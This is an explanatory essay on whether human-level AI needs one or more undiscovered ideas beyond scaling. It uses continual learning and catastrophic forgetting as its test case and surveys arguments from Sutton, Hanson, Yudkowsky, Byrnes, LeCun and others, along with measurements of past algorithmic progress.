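# Does human-level AI need several separate breakthroughs? The question, and the test case of long-term memory in neural networks

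## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

Human-level AI is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people do, including learning a new job. Researchers disagree about what still separates present systems from it. Some expect that scaling existing methods, with more computation, more data and larger models, will be enough. Others think at least one idea is missing and that scaling can't make up for it. People in this debate often call such an idea a "secret sauce". The candidate they name most often is long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training without losing earlier knowledge.

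Suppose an insurance office takes on a person and an AI assistant on the same day. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. On the first day the assistant may well be better at the job, since it knows more insurance law and works faster. Six months later, the person has learned that one local garage inflates its repair estimates and that the regional manager wants the figure before the explanation. She can also tell from the opening lines of a letter that a claim will end in a dispute, though she could not fully write down how. The assistant has a file of notes, which software loads each morning for it to work from, but the numbers that make up the model have not changed since the first day.

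People in the field already compare AI agents to employees. Simon Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as wanting an AI agent to be almost like an employee or intern one would hire. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares a long job for today's agents to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. Better notes and larger models might close the gap between these agents and an employee, or closing it might take an idea nobody has had yet.

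### Weights, training and the context window

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. In training, a program gives the network some examples, measures the error in its output, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each weight w becomes

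w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error on the current examples (the "loss"), ∂L/∂w measures how L responds to a small change in w, and η is a small step size. After an enormous number of these steps, whatever the network has learned is in the weights. There is no separate store for it.

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of material, for example so that it follows instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. For example, a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts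 only the 65,536 numbers in A and B. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on an AI news site, compares the correction to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that it would take an unmanageable number of sticky notes to make a motorcycle repair manual.

Once developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. Transformer points out that this is useful because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on everyone's feedback. The context window holds the text the model can read at one time. This text varies from one use to the next and affects the answer, but it doesn't change the weights. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, or word fragments, which Transformer puts at about 25 novels. For anything that doesn't fit in the window, or that happened in an earlier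 session, products rely on external memory, which consists of notes, databases or past conversations stored outside the weights. Software copies the relevant parts into the window, which is how a chatbot appears to remember a returning user.

### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning means learning from a stream of new material over time while keeping what came earlier. The insurance employee does it without noticing. For the assistant to do the same, its weights would have to keep changing during the job without erasing its old abilities. Researchers call this retention and measure it as the network's accuracy on earlier material after it has learned later material. Developers mostly avoid the problem. According to Transformer, they update a model by retraining it on the old material plus the new, which is like making a driver repeat the whole course to learn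 parallel parking.

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new material alone. The formula above suggests the cause. L measures the error on the current examples only, so nothing in the step protects the weights on which older knowledge depends. Researchers first saw the effect in very small networks more than 35 years ago. People forget too, but usually more slowly. Transformer's writer passed calculus twelve years ago and expects to fail a calculus test today, but that is much slower than losing calculus within a week of starting statistics.

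A different fault is loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. A network can have either fault without the other. Good retention alone doesn't show that a network can keep learning, since a model with fixed weights has perfect retention but learns nothing new.

Several remedies will come up repeatedly. Replay mixes old examples, stored or generated by the model, into training on new ones. Distillation trains a model to match the output probabilities of another model, or of an earlier or better informed copy of itself. Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it is in use, by training on the material it is reading.

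### Facts, events and skills

Psychologists divide long-term memory by what it holds. *Human-inspired Perspectives* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of memory in people and in AI, illustrates the division with a bicycle. Knowing that a bicycle has two wheels is semantic memory, or memory for facts. Remembering a ride last Sunday is episodic memory, or memory for events. Being able to ride is procedural memory, or memory for skills. The survey also divides AI memory by where it is stored. Parametric memory is in the model's weights, also called parameters, and non-parametric memory is in outside stores such as databases.

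Together, the two divisions show where the office assistant falls short. Its notes can hold facts, such as the garage inflating its estimates, and they can also record last Tuesday's telephone call. But spotting the troublesome letter is a skill, and skills are hard to pass on in writing. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. The boundary is blurred, though, because notes can carry some skill. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a language model can pick up a task from text in its window. Experiments are needed to find out how much skill notes can carry.

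Language models do have long-term memory. Their weights store a vast amount of it, including skills, but the models have no way to store new memories there after release.

### What people mean by "secret sauce"

In business, "secret sauce" means a company's private techniques, and some research on AI uses the phrase that way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It split the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into effects of computation, of progress shared across the field, of the individual developer and of the individual model. For the best models, computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. This result concerns how much companies gain by keeping techniques secret. The transformer,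 the published network design behind most current language models, would count as shared progress. Since most of the models in the data already use it, the regression cannot measure what it contributed, much less the value of an idea that no model yet contains.

The other meaning comes from a debate about how suddenly AI would become powerful, which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side in 2018, arguing in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that the change would be gradual. Christiano asked whether general ability depends on some "secret sauce" that no amount of other effort can replace, and answered that it probably does not.

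*Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, finds four questions bundled in the phrase:

- Is progress in AI lumpy, so that a few large insights matter more than a great many small ones?
- Is intelligence simple, perhaps in the technical sense that a short program could produce it (low "Kolmogorov complexity")?
- Is its core intelligible, so that people could understand how it works?
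- Can one specialise in intelligence itself, as a manufacturer specialises in cars? Or is the word an umbrella for many separate technologies, in the way that a city is many things at once and nobody is in the business of cities as such?

Believers in a secret sauce have tended to answer yes to all four questions, but a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. A short program may be unintelligible. Progress may be lumpy because human-level AI takes ten large and unrelated ideas, in which case it isn't simple. Simplicity also doesn't show that anything is missing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes this point about the idea that intelligence rests on one algorithm ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI). Discovering the algorithm might bring a jump in progress if nobody has found it yet, but if deep learning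 already is the algorithm, the main remaining task is to gather enough hardware.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether AI would take a few big insights or many small ones. The present dispute is about whether the field already has what it needs or must still find one or more distinct ideas. Someone who thinks intelligence is simple can take either side. In this report, a "secret sauce" is a distinct, undiscovered idea without which AI would not reach human level, however much developers scaled existing methods. The definition doesn't require sudden progress, because even a decisive idea might bring only gradual gains if computing power were short.

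The size of an advance matters too. Rice's wiki contrasts the secret sauce, a big breakthrough, with a "missing gear", a minor adjustment that completes a design. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the term with a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in. For memory, a missing gear might be a better schedule for mixing old examples into training, and a secret sauce might be a kind of learning unlike the weight-by-weight steps described above. The distinction is hard to apply consistently, because a small change can have a large effect and people tend to judge the size of an idea by its effect. The wiki's own notes at one point count an essential last gear as a secret sauce.

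### When an innovation counts as separate

An idea counts as a separate innovation on the way to human-level AI only if it is necessary, scaling would not produce it, and it would not come as a by-product of finding the other missing ideas.

Whether a capability is necessary depends on the goal. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* defines AGI as AI that could fully automate AI research and development, and such a system might conceivably still be unable to learn an insurance clerk's job. Transformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects language models to have a transformational impact even without continual learning. He could be right even if human-level AI requires continual learning.

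It is hard to establish whether scaling produces an ability. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Engineers wrote a workaround, then found that the assumption behind it no longer held for Claude Opus 4.5. A limitation can thus disappear from one model to the next without an announced breakthrough. But successive models differ in training methods as well as size, so the disappearance alone does not show that scale was the cause. Rice's wiki also raises the possibility that machine learning will find the sauce by search, as evolution did. If ordinary training at larger scale found it, scaling would have been enough.

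The innovations must be independent, so counting the defects of AI systems does not tell us how many innovations are needed. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top level, at least a thousand times what a professional could fit into a lifetime. It also asks whether a network that has learned from photographs of bananas would recognise a cartoon banana. One innovation might solve both problems, learning from little experience and coping with the unfamiliar, because a system that generalised well would presumably need less experience.

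The number of innovations also depends on what counts as one. A new architecture changes how the network's parts connect and compute. A new training method changes how the weights get their values. New software around the model (a "harness" or "scaffold") supplies notes, tools and instructions without changing the network. The Anthropic presentation counts all of these as software progress, along with better data and prompting, and its author guesses that they drove about half of AI progress over five years. Mertens and colleagues attribute a far larger share of progress at the frontier to computation, but they compare a single test score with training computation, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. Counting good note-taking programs as well as new architectures would raise the number of recent innovations from a few to dozens.

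### Why memory is the test case, and three claims to keep apart

Long-term memory is a good test case for several reasons. Prominent people have taken a position on it. Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers, calls continual learning a huge bottleneck in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed on Patel's podcast. Patel argues that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. Memory also has a simple basic test, in which researchers teach a network one thing, then another, and test it on the first. People can do this, apparently with the help of a fast and a slow memory system in the brain, so it is possible. Finally, researchers have tried to supply long-term memory through architecture, training and outside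 software, so these approaches can be compared.

The discussion often runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The mildest is that memory is unsolved, meaning that no AI system in general use learns on the job and retains what it learned the way an employee does. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, supports this directly, saying that language models "remain largely static" after deployment. The post also proposes a remedy, which Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats as a published design that Google has not yet built into a product.

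A stronger claim is that memory needs a new idea. *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* argues that language models took off once designers built a rich short-term memory into the network itself, and that long-term memory must be built in too because attaching external databases is not enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, agrees that models do not learn as people do but rejects the conclusion that a new idea is needed. He expects continued scaling to yield something indistinguishable from human learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said only that the problem may be easier than it seems, which could be true even if it needs a new idea, as long as that idea is not hard to find.

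The strongest claim is that human-level AI needs several new ideas. Long-term memory can account for at most one of them. If researchers solve it with a new idea, that confirms that one was missing, but not whether there are others. If scaling solves it, memory is no longer the leading candidate for a problem that needs a new idea, but researchers would still have to find out whether scaling also solves other problems, such as the amount of practice AlphaStar needs.

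## Arguments from first principles: one general mechanism or several

People argued about how many ideas human-level AI would need long before there were language models to test. Much of that argument starts from what intelligence is, or from how inventions usually come about, rather than from any particular system. Some people think nothing important is missing. Others think one central idea is missing, or that intelligence is a collection of parts and researchers still have several to find.

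### General methods and more computation

The best-known text for the first view is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while, but others then overtook them using simpler, more general methods and far more computation. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives an example from medicine. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked whatever the doctors couldn't put into words, just as a similar program would have lacked the insurance employee's feel for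 a troublesome letter.

Sutton concluded that the contents of a mind are too complex to build in, so designers should stop trying and build in only methods that let a system discover them. If he is right, researchers don't need to invent each human ability separately, because a good enough learner would acquire them.

The scaling hypothesis is the further claim that the field already has such a learner. On this view, a large network trained to predict what comes next in enough varied material will develop other abilities because they improve its predictions, so nobody has to design them separately. For example, a network predicting how the last letter in a disputed insurance claim ends will do better if it has learned the relevant law, can add up the damages, and can work out what each side wants.

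There is some evidence that learning to predict can produce a model of the world that nobody designed. In 2022, according to Transformer, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity had come to represent the board. But good predictions don't guarantee that the model of the world is sound. In a later study, researchers trained models to predict driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, then found that the map inside them was full of nonsensical routes.

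"The Bitter Lesson" compares general methods with hand-built knowledge, so it doesn't show that researchers have found all the general methods they need. The transformer is itself a general method that somebody had to invent. A well-known 2020 paper on scaling plotted the performance of transformers and of LSTMs, an older type of network, against computation, and the two curves differ. A new idea can therefore change how well a network performs with a given amount of computation.

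A researcher can also accept Sutton's lesson entirely and still think that language models are the wrong general method. David Silver, who studied under Sutton, led the reinforcement learning research at Google's DeepMind, where his team's AlphaZero used a single algorithm to beat specialised programs at several games. He has since raised over $1 billion for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence with systems that learn by experience and play without imitating human data. Like proponents of the scaling hypothesis, he is betting on one general mechanism, but a different one.

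### One missing core

In the passages that *Secret sauce for intelligence* collects from his dispute with Yudkowsky, Hanson concedes that if one or two insights were enough to build such an AI, and nobody saw this coming, a small team might build one and stay ahead of everyone else long enough to matter. He doubts that both conditions would hold.

Yudkowsky thought it likely. He reasoned that people are good at a very wide range of things for which evolution did not prepare them, from farming to rocketry. Although these activities look different on the surface, they presumably share some deeper problems, and whatever solves those problems is general intelligence. The wiki reproduces a version of this argument from Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote. According to that version, the human advantage comes from some set of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains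 and other resources, and nobody knows how many items the set has. The argument therefore supports a common core much better than it supports a core with only one part, since farming and rocketry could both depend on the same six mechanisms.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, makes the fullest recent case that AI is missing one core mechanism. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he counts a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects that language models will never do this, whatever training or software developers add. He reasons that some algorithm can do it because humans can, and he thinks the place to look for that algorithm is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

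Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the whole sheet as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns vision, language, movement and science. People can take up a new field, such as industrial design, with the brain they already have. The brain's design must also fit in the genome, which limits how complicated it can be. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the layers, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" still to be found, and that AI companies are making up for the lack of it with huge amounts of computation and labour.

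He guesses that someone who knew the algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. He thinks the new approach might need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes progress through language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. He thinks AGI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years but doesn't claim to know.

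It seems safe to infer from the brain that some algorithm can do what people do. The genome is weaker evidence for a single general mechanism than it looks. It holds about 750 megabytes, much of it irrelevant to the brain, but that much plain text would fill some 250,000 pages. This limits the complexity of the brain's design but leaves room for hundreds of separate mechanisms. The failed theories show that neuroscientists don't understand the cortex, not that AI researchers lack an algorithm that does the same job. Some of Byrnes's critics suspect that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world much as a transformer does, and that language models lack something closer to the smaller structures underneath the cortex. In that case, human-level AI might be a language model with additions, and how many it needs would again be an open question.

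Byrnes takes up the objection that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found the core already. He grants that a very profitable breakthrough rarely goes undiscovered for years after it becomes possible. But he points to wheels on suitcases and to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem that carries a $1 million prize and may have a short proof. These cases show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't show that there is such an idea left to find in AI.

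Byrnes's critics also deny that a simple idea would bring quick results. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet getting from there to today's systems took years. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that language models have improved through a long run of small steps partly because they depend on data and computation, a dependence that a brain-like system wouldn't share. His reply relies on his estimate of how little computation such a system needs, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that estimate.

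Byrnes says in this essay that he won't argue for his claim that language models can't reach human-level AI. Elsewhere he has made a narrower argument about memory, that a system which learned by imitation cannot become a true continual learner, and readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have debated it. One objects that language models no longer learn by imitation alone. Developers also change the weights through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then choose to freeze them before release. This reader suspects that the obstacle is mostly cost. A company that replaces its model every few months gains little by letting each customer's copy learn separately, since the customer would have to start again after every upgrade. Another reader takes Byrnes to mean that a continual learner has to train as one from the start. Neither reader offers an experiment, though experiments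 could address the question.

### Many parts

Hanson bases his own position on innovation in the economy and in ecology, where he says the vast majority of it consists of small gains that add up. He sees no reason for AI to be different. If intelligence is like a city, it improves as cities do, through changes to roads, drains, schools and markets. He says a formal dataset of software projects would change his mind if it showed unusually large, general and lumpy gains in some class of AI programs.

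That is a fair challenge, but such a dataset could not settle the matter, because most innovations can be small while one rare innovation accounts for most of the value. Hanson accepts that neither view is easy to disprove. If progress consists of hundreds of small and partly interchangeable improvements, then much remains to be invented, but perhaps no single invention is indispensable. Someone could therefore agree with Hanson and put the number of secret sauces at zero.

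Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set out the classic version of the many-parts view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent on its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder relies on others that start the tower, add blocks and stop building. The agent that adds blocks relies in turn on agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Minsky thought that intelligence came from the variety of these agents, not from any single principle. But we can't infer from a description of a finished mind how many inventions it takes to make one. A single learning method might produce many specialised agents inside one network, so Minsky's account of the mind could be correct even if Sutton is right about how to build one.

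Brenden Lake and three co-authors gave a more specific list in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (2017). They argued that people start early in life with intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects persist and don't pass through each other, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals. In their account, people then learn by building new concepts out of parts they already have, forming causal models of how what they observe came about, and learning to learn, so that earlier tasks make later ones quicker. They added that a mind must be able to use these rich models fast enough to act.

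One of their examples is the Atari game Frostbite. A well-known game-playing program trained on about 924 hours of play and still did far worse than human players who had practiced for roughly two hours. A person who has learned the game can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the program would have to train again.

The comparison with people shows that the programs of the time lacked something, but it is much harder to say whether they lacked five separate things. Language models have since acquired a form of learning to learn, because they can pick up a task from examples in the context window, and nobody designed a separate part for it. Some human ingredients may not be needed either. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggests in Transformer that people may simply be better at learning what matters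 in the human world. An inborn interest in faces, for example, would not help an AI predict how a protein folds, but it would be of some help in an insurance office. The argument therefore works better for specialised AI than for AI that can do everything people do.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has come closest to an engineering plan. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" divides a mind into six modules, none of them specifically for long-term memory. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what will happen next, and a cost module scores how bad each outcome would be. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other five to the task at hand.

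JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) is the part of LeCun's plan that departs most clearly from language models. While a language model predicts the next piece of text, JEPA first compresses what it observes into a more abstract description, discarding detail, and makes predictions about that description. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun hopes that an agent with a good world model could try out actions in simulation and so need far less trial and error.

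Transformer describes the same plan as "two related but separable bets", one on world models and the other on reinforcement learning. The six-module design therefore contains at most two new ideas. Language model developers already use reinforcement learning heavily, though mostly on tasks with clear right answers, and the Othello result suggests that some kind of world model can arise without a special module. The New York maps are the best reason to think LeCun might still be right about world models.

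### Would a missing idea bring a sudden jump?

People who debate this online sometimes contrast two possible worlds. In the first, researchers already have every idea they need, and AI agents progress from intern to junior developer to senior researcher as developers scale them up. This may happen quickly, but each model is only somewhat better than the last. In the second, something is missing, perhaps a form of continual learning that lets a model reorganise its concepts as it works. Without it, language models become superb at many tasks but cannot carry a long scientific project from start to finish. When somebody finds the missing piece, they add it to a system that already has encyclopedic knowledge, great speed and an enormous working memory, so the first AI that can do human-like research would be superhuman in those other respects from the start.

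The usual reply is that the first versions of new ideas are weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were arguably the largest advance of their time. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released the first such model, and progress stayed fairly smooth throughout. Developers also tend to try an idea on small models before they risk a large training run on it. One participant who makes this reply still sees about a 10 percent chance that a breakthrough will take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within roughly a month. The same participant sees about a 40 percent chance of a milder case, in which very powerful AI arrives while an idea less than a year old is substantially speeding up progress.

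I think the disagreement is about whether a partial version of the missing idea would be useful. Byrnes expects that it won't be, because a new kind of AI will look unimpressive next to language models until it is nearly finished. His critics expect developers to combine an early version with a language model and profit from it straight away. For memory, either could happen. An assistant that retained a tenth of what it learned in a week would be worth paying for. But if learning made it lose some of its old skills, its developer might not release it until that was fixed, and customers would then see a sudden improvement.

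### How long might missing ideas take to find?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against the common inference that human-level AI is far off because it needs a new idea. He reasons that the brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely be one too, and it will probably use deep learning. LeCun, for example, rejects language models but not deep learning. The missing step would then be about as large as the transformer, which appeared nine years before the post, or at most as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

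To turn this into a forecast he uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that the wait ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

With T = 9, the chance reaches 25 percent after three years and 50 percent after nine. With T = 16, it reaches 25 percent after a little over five years. So on this rule, even someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as the transformer or deep learning should allow a 25 percent chance that it is found within three to five years. If anything, Alexander expects the idea sooner, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI will increasingly help them. Scaling the idea up should also be quicker, because the data centres already exist. He adds that companies have little reason to look hard for alternatives while scaling works,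 but would try out a stock of existing proposals if scaling stopped working.

The argument shows that "it needs a new idea" and "it is decades away" are separate claims, but its numbers are less trustworthy. The same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for another idea as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning. The result also depends heavily on which past idea one picks. If the missing idea is only as big as chain of thought, the most recent item on Alexander's list (2024), there is a 25 percent chance that it arrives within about eight months. Most importantly, the rule estimates when an idea of a certain size will arrive, not whether it will be the one AI was missing.

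Alexander considers one new paradigm. If several are needed, the wait depends on whether researchers can look for them at the same time or must find them in order. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find each missing idea at a constant average rate of 0.2 a year. The probability of finding one particular idea within five years is then 1 − e^(−0.2 × 5), or 63 percent. If three ideas are missing and separate groups look for them at the same time, the probability of finding all three within five years is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25 percent. If researchers can't start on each idea until they have found the one before it, the probability is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + ½), or 8 percent.

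| What is missing | Found within five years at 0.2 a year | Found within five years at 0.4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | 63% | 86% |
| Three ideas, sought in parallel | 25% | 65% |
| Three ideas, each needing the one before | 8% | 32% |

At the slower rate, the number of ideas needed matters a lot. But doubling the rate raises the chance that three parallel searches all succeed to 65 percent, which helps as much as needing only one idea instead of three.

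The parallel figures also assume that the searches succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. Even if finding one idea doesn't supply another, their dates of discovery can be closely linked. More computation for experiments, or AI that could do research, would speed up every search, and a collapse in funding would slow them all. Suppose there is an even chance that automated research arrives early. If it does, each idea has a 90 percent chance of discovery within five years, and if it doesn't, 36 percent. Each idea alone still has a 63 percent chance, but the chance of finding all three is now the average of 0.9³ and 0.36³, about 39 percent, instead of the 25 percent that independence would give. So people who expect a long delay because several ideas are missing must also argue that the ideas have to come in order, or that nothing will speed up all the searches together.

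### Why the ingredients are hard to count

None of these arguments establishes how many ideas are missing, because the number depends on how one divides up the abilities. Learning on the job can count as one ability or as several: storing new knowledge without erasing the old, deciding what is worth keeping, and learning from few examples. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI worker that learns continually but a hundred times more slowly than a person, so a colleague would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. It might never forget anything and still be useless in an office, so an employer would regard memory and quick learning as one requirement. Lake and his co-authors would instead put quick learning under their own headings, alongside causal models and learning to learn.

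The same problem comes up when critics of scaling name what they think is missing. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, believes that language models can only recombine what they have already stored. He told the publication Transformer that they need a symbolic part, meaning an explicit network of concepts that a system can keep revising after release. This could count as an idea about reasoning or equally as a proposal for long-term memory, since he objects that the model's weights and architecture are fixed. If his approach worked, it might solve two problems that others list separately, or it might turn out that revising concepts and retaining skills need quite different methods. Researchers can find out only by building such a system and seeing which other abilities improve with it, not by refining the definitions.

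## What the record of past AI progress shows

The ideas researchers have already found are easier to study than the missing ones. If a few large ideas produced most of the progress so far, human-level AI may well require another. A record of many small improvements would instead support Hanson's view.

### How much computation each idea saved

Researchers usually measure the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computation needed for the same result. If the old method takes 1,000 hours to reach a certain accuracy and the new one takes 250 hours on the same computer, the gain is 4. The gain can change with the size of the job, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C), where C is the computation the old method uses. The new method gets the same result with C /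 f(C).

They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. After analysing hundreds of language models, Ho's group concluded that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, on top of the growth in computing power. Another researcher has since argued that this figure may be about ten times too high, because methods improved while computing budgets grew, and the two effects are hard to separate.

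Gundlach's group began with removal experiments, or ablations. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation the network then needed to reach a fixed accuracy. The components included the way the network marks word order, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and the normalisation that keeps signals inside the network within a steady range. Most changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (the older type of network), multiply to 21.7, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying the gains from separate papers will overestimate progress.

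The group then added other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The total was still only about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that some ideas save more computation as models grow. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted this curve to the results:

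L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here L is the error in predicting text, 1.9 is the estimated part of that error that no model could remove, and A is a constant. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks with more computation. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in computation removes about 19 percent of the transformer's remaining error and 14 percent of the LSTM's. Because this difference compounds, an LSTM would need about 200 million times more computation to get the improvement that a transformer gets from a million times more. Without four refinements introduced after 2017, the transformer's α was 0.089, so those refinements barely changed it.

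The other change that matters more at larger scale is in how developers divide computation between model size and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any increase into a larger model. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times the computation would train a model about 29 times larger on only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, in a paper known as "Chinchilla" after the model they trained, found that model size and data should grow about equally, which in this example means roughly tenfold each.

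Extrapolating to the computation of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at a total gain of 3,360:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data against model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two largest changes together give a gain of about 1,300, whose base-10 logarithm is 3.12. That is 88 percent of 3.53, the logarithm of 3,360. On the same scale, the two changes account for about 72 percent of the 22,000 that the group set out to explain. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data or many small, untested innovations.

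The result favours a few large ideas over many small ones, but that conclusion depends on what counts as an idea. The rebalancing corrected a mistake in earlier advice, which came partly from experiments on models that were too small. The transformer relied on attention, a way for the network to weigh every word against every other, but translation systems had used a form of attention since 2014. A historian could describe the 2017 paper as one large idea or as a good combination of several medium-sized ones.

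The numbers are also uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 assume that the same curves hold at tens of thousands of times more computation. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even with curves that still matched the small-scale measurements. The two changes account for most of the gain across that range. Better tuning of the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and very few have tried to scale LSTMs.

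The choice of reference model matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all with mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Someone could therefore keep measuring rapid progress against a 2012 network even if nobody improved on the methods already in use.

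An idea that helps large models a lot can show only a modest benefit in a small experiment, which may be the most useful finding for the search for missing ideas. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some methods do worse in small models and better in large ones. Researchers mostly test new ways of giving networks long-term memory on small networks, so they could overlook a good one.

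Predicting text more efficiently is also different from gaining a new ability. A gain of 352 means that an LSTM could match the transformer with 352 times the computation. An idea that scaling could never replace would have an infinite gain on some task, and a study that compares errors along two smooth curves can't detect that. The distinction can matter less in practice. No developer in 2023 could have paid for a training run hundreds of times larger than the ones they were already struggling to afford, so the transformer was indispensable in practical terms even if scaling could have replaced it in principle.

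### Jumps and changes of pace

People who doubt that AI depends on a few big ideas often point out that technology rarely advances in sudden jumps. The most systematic attempt to check this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, then looked for historical data. Many of the suggestions came from questions they had posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 delivers 100 years of progress in five years, which they count as a jump of 95 years.

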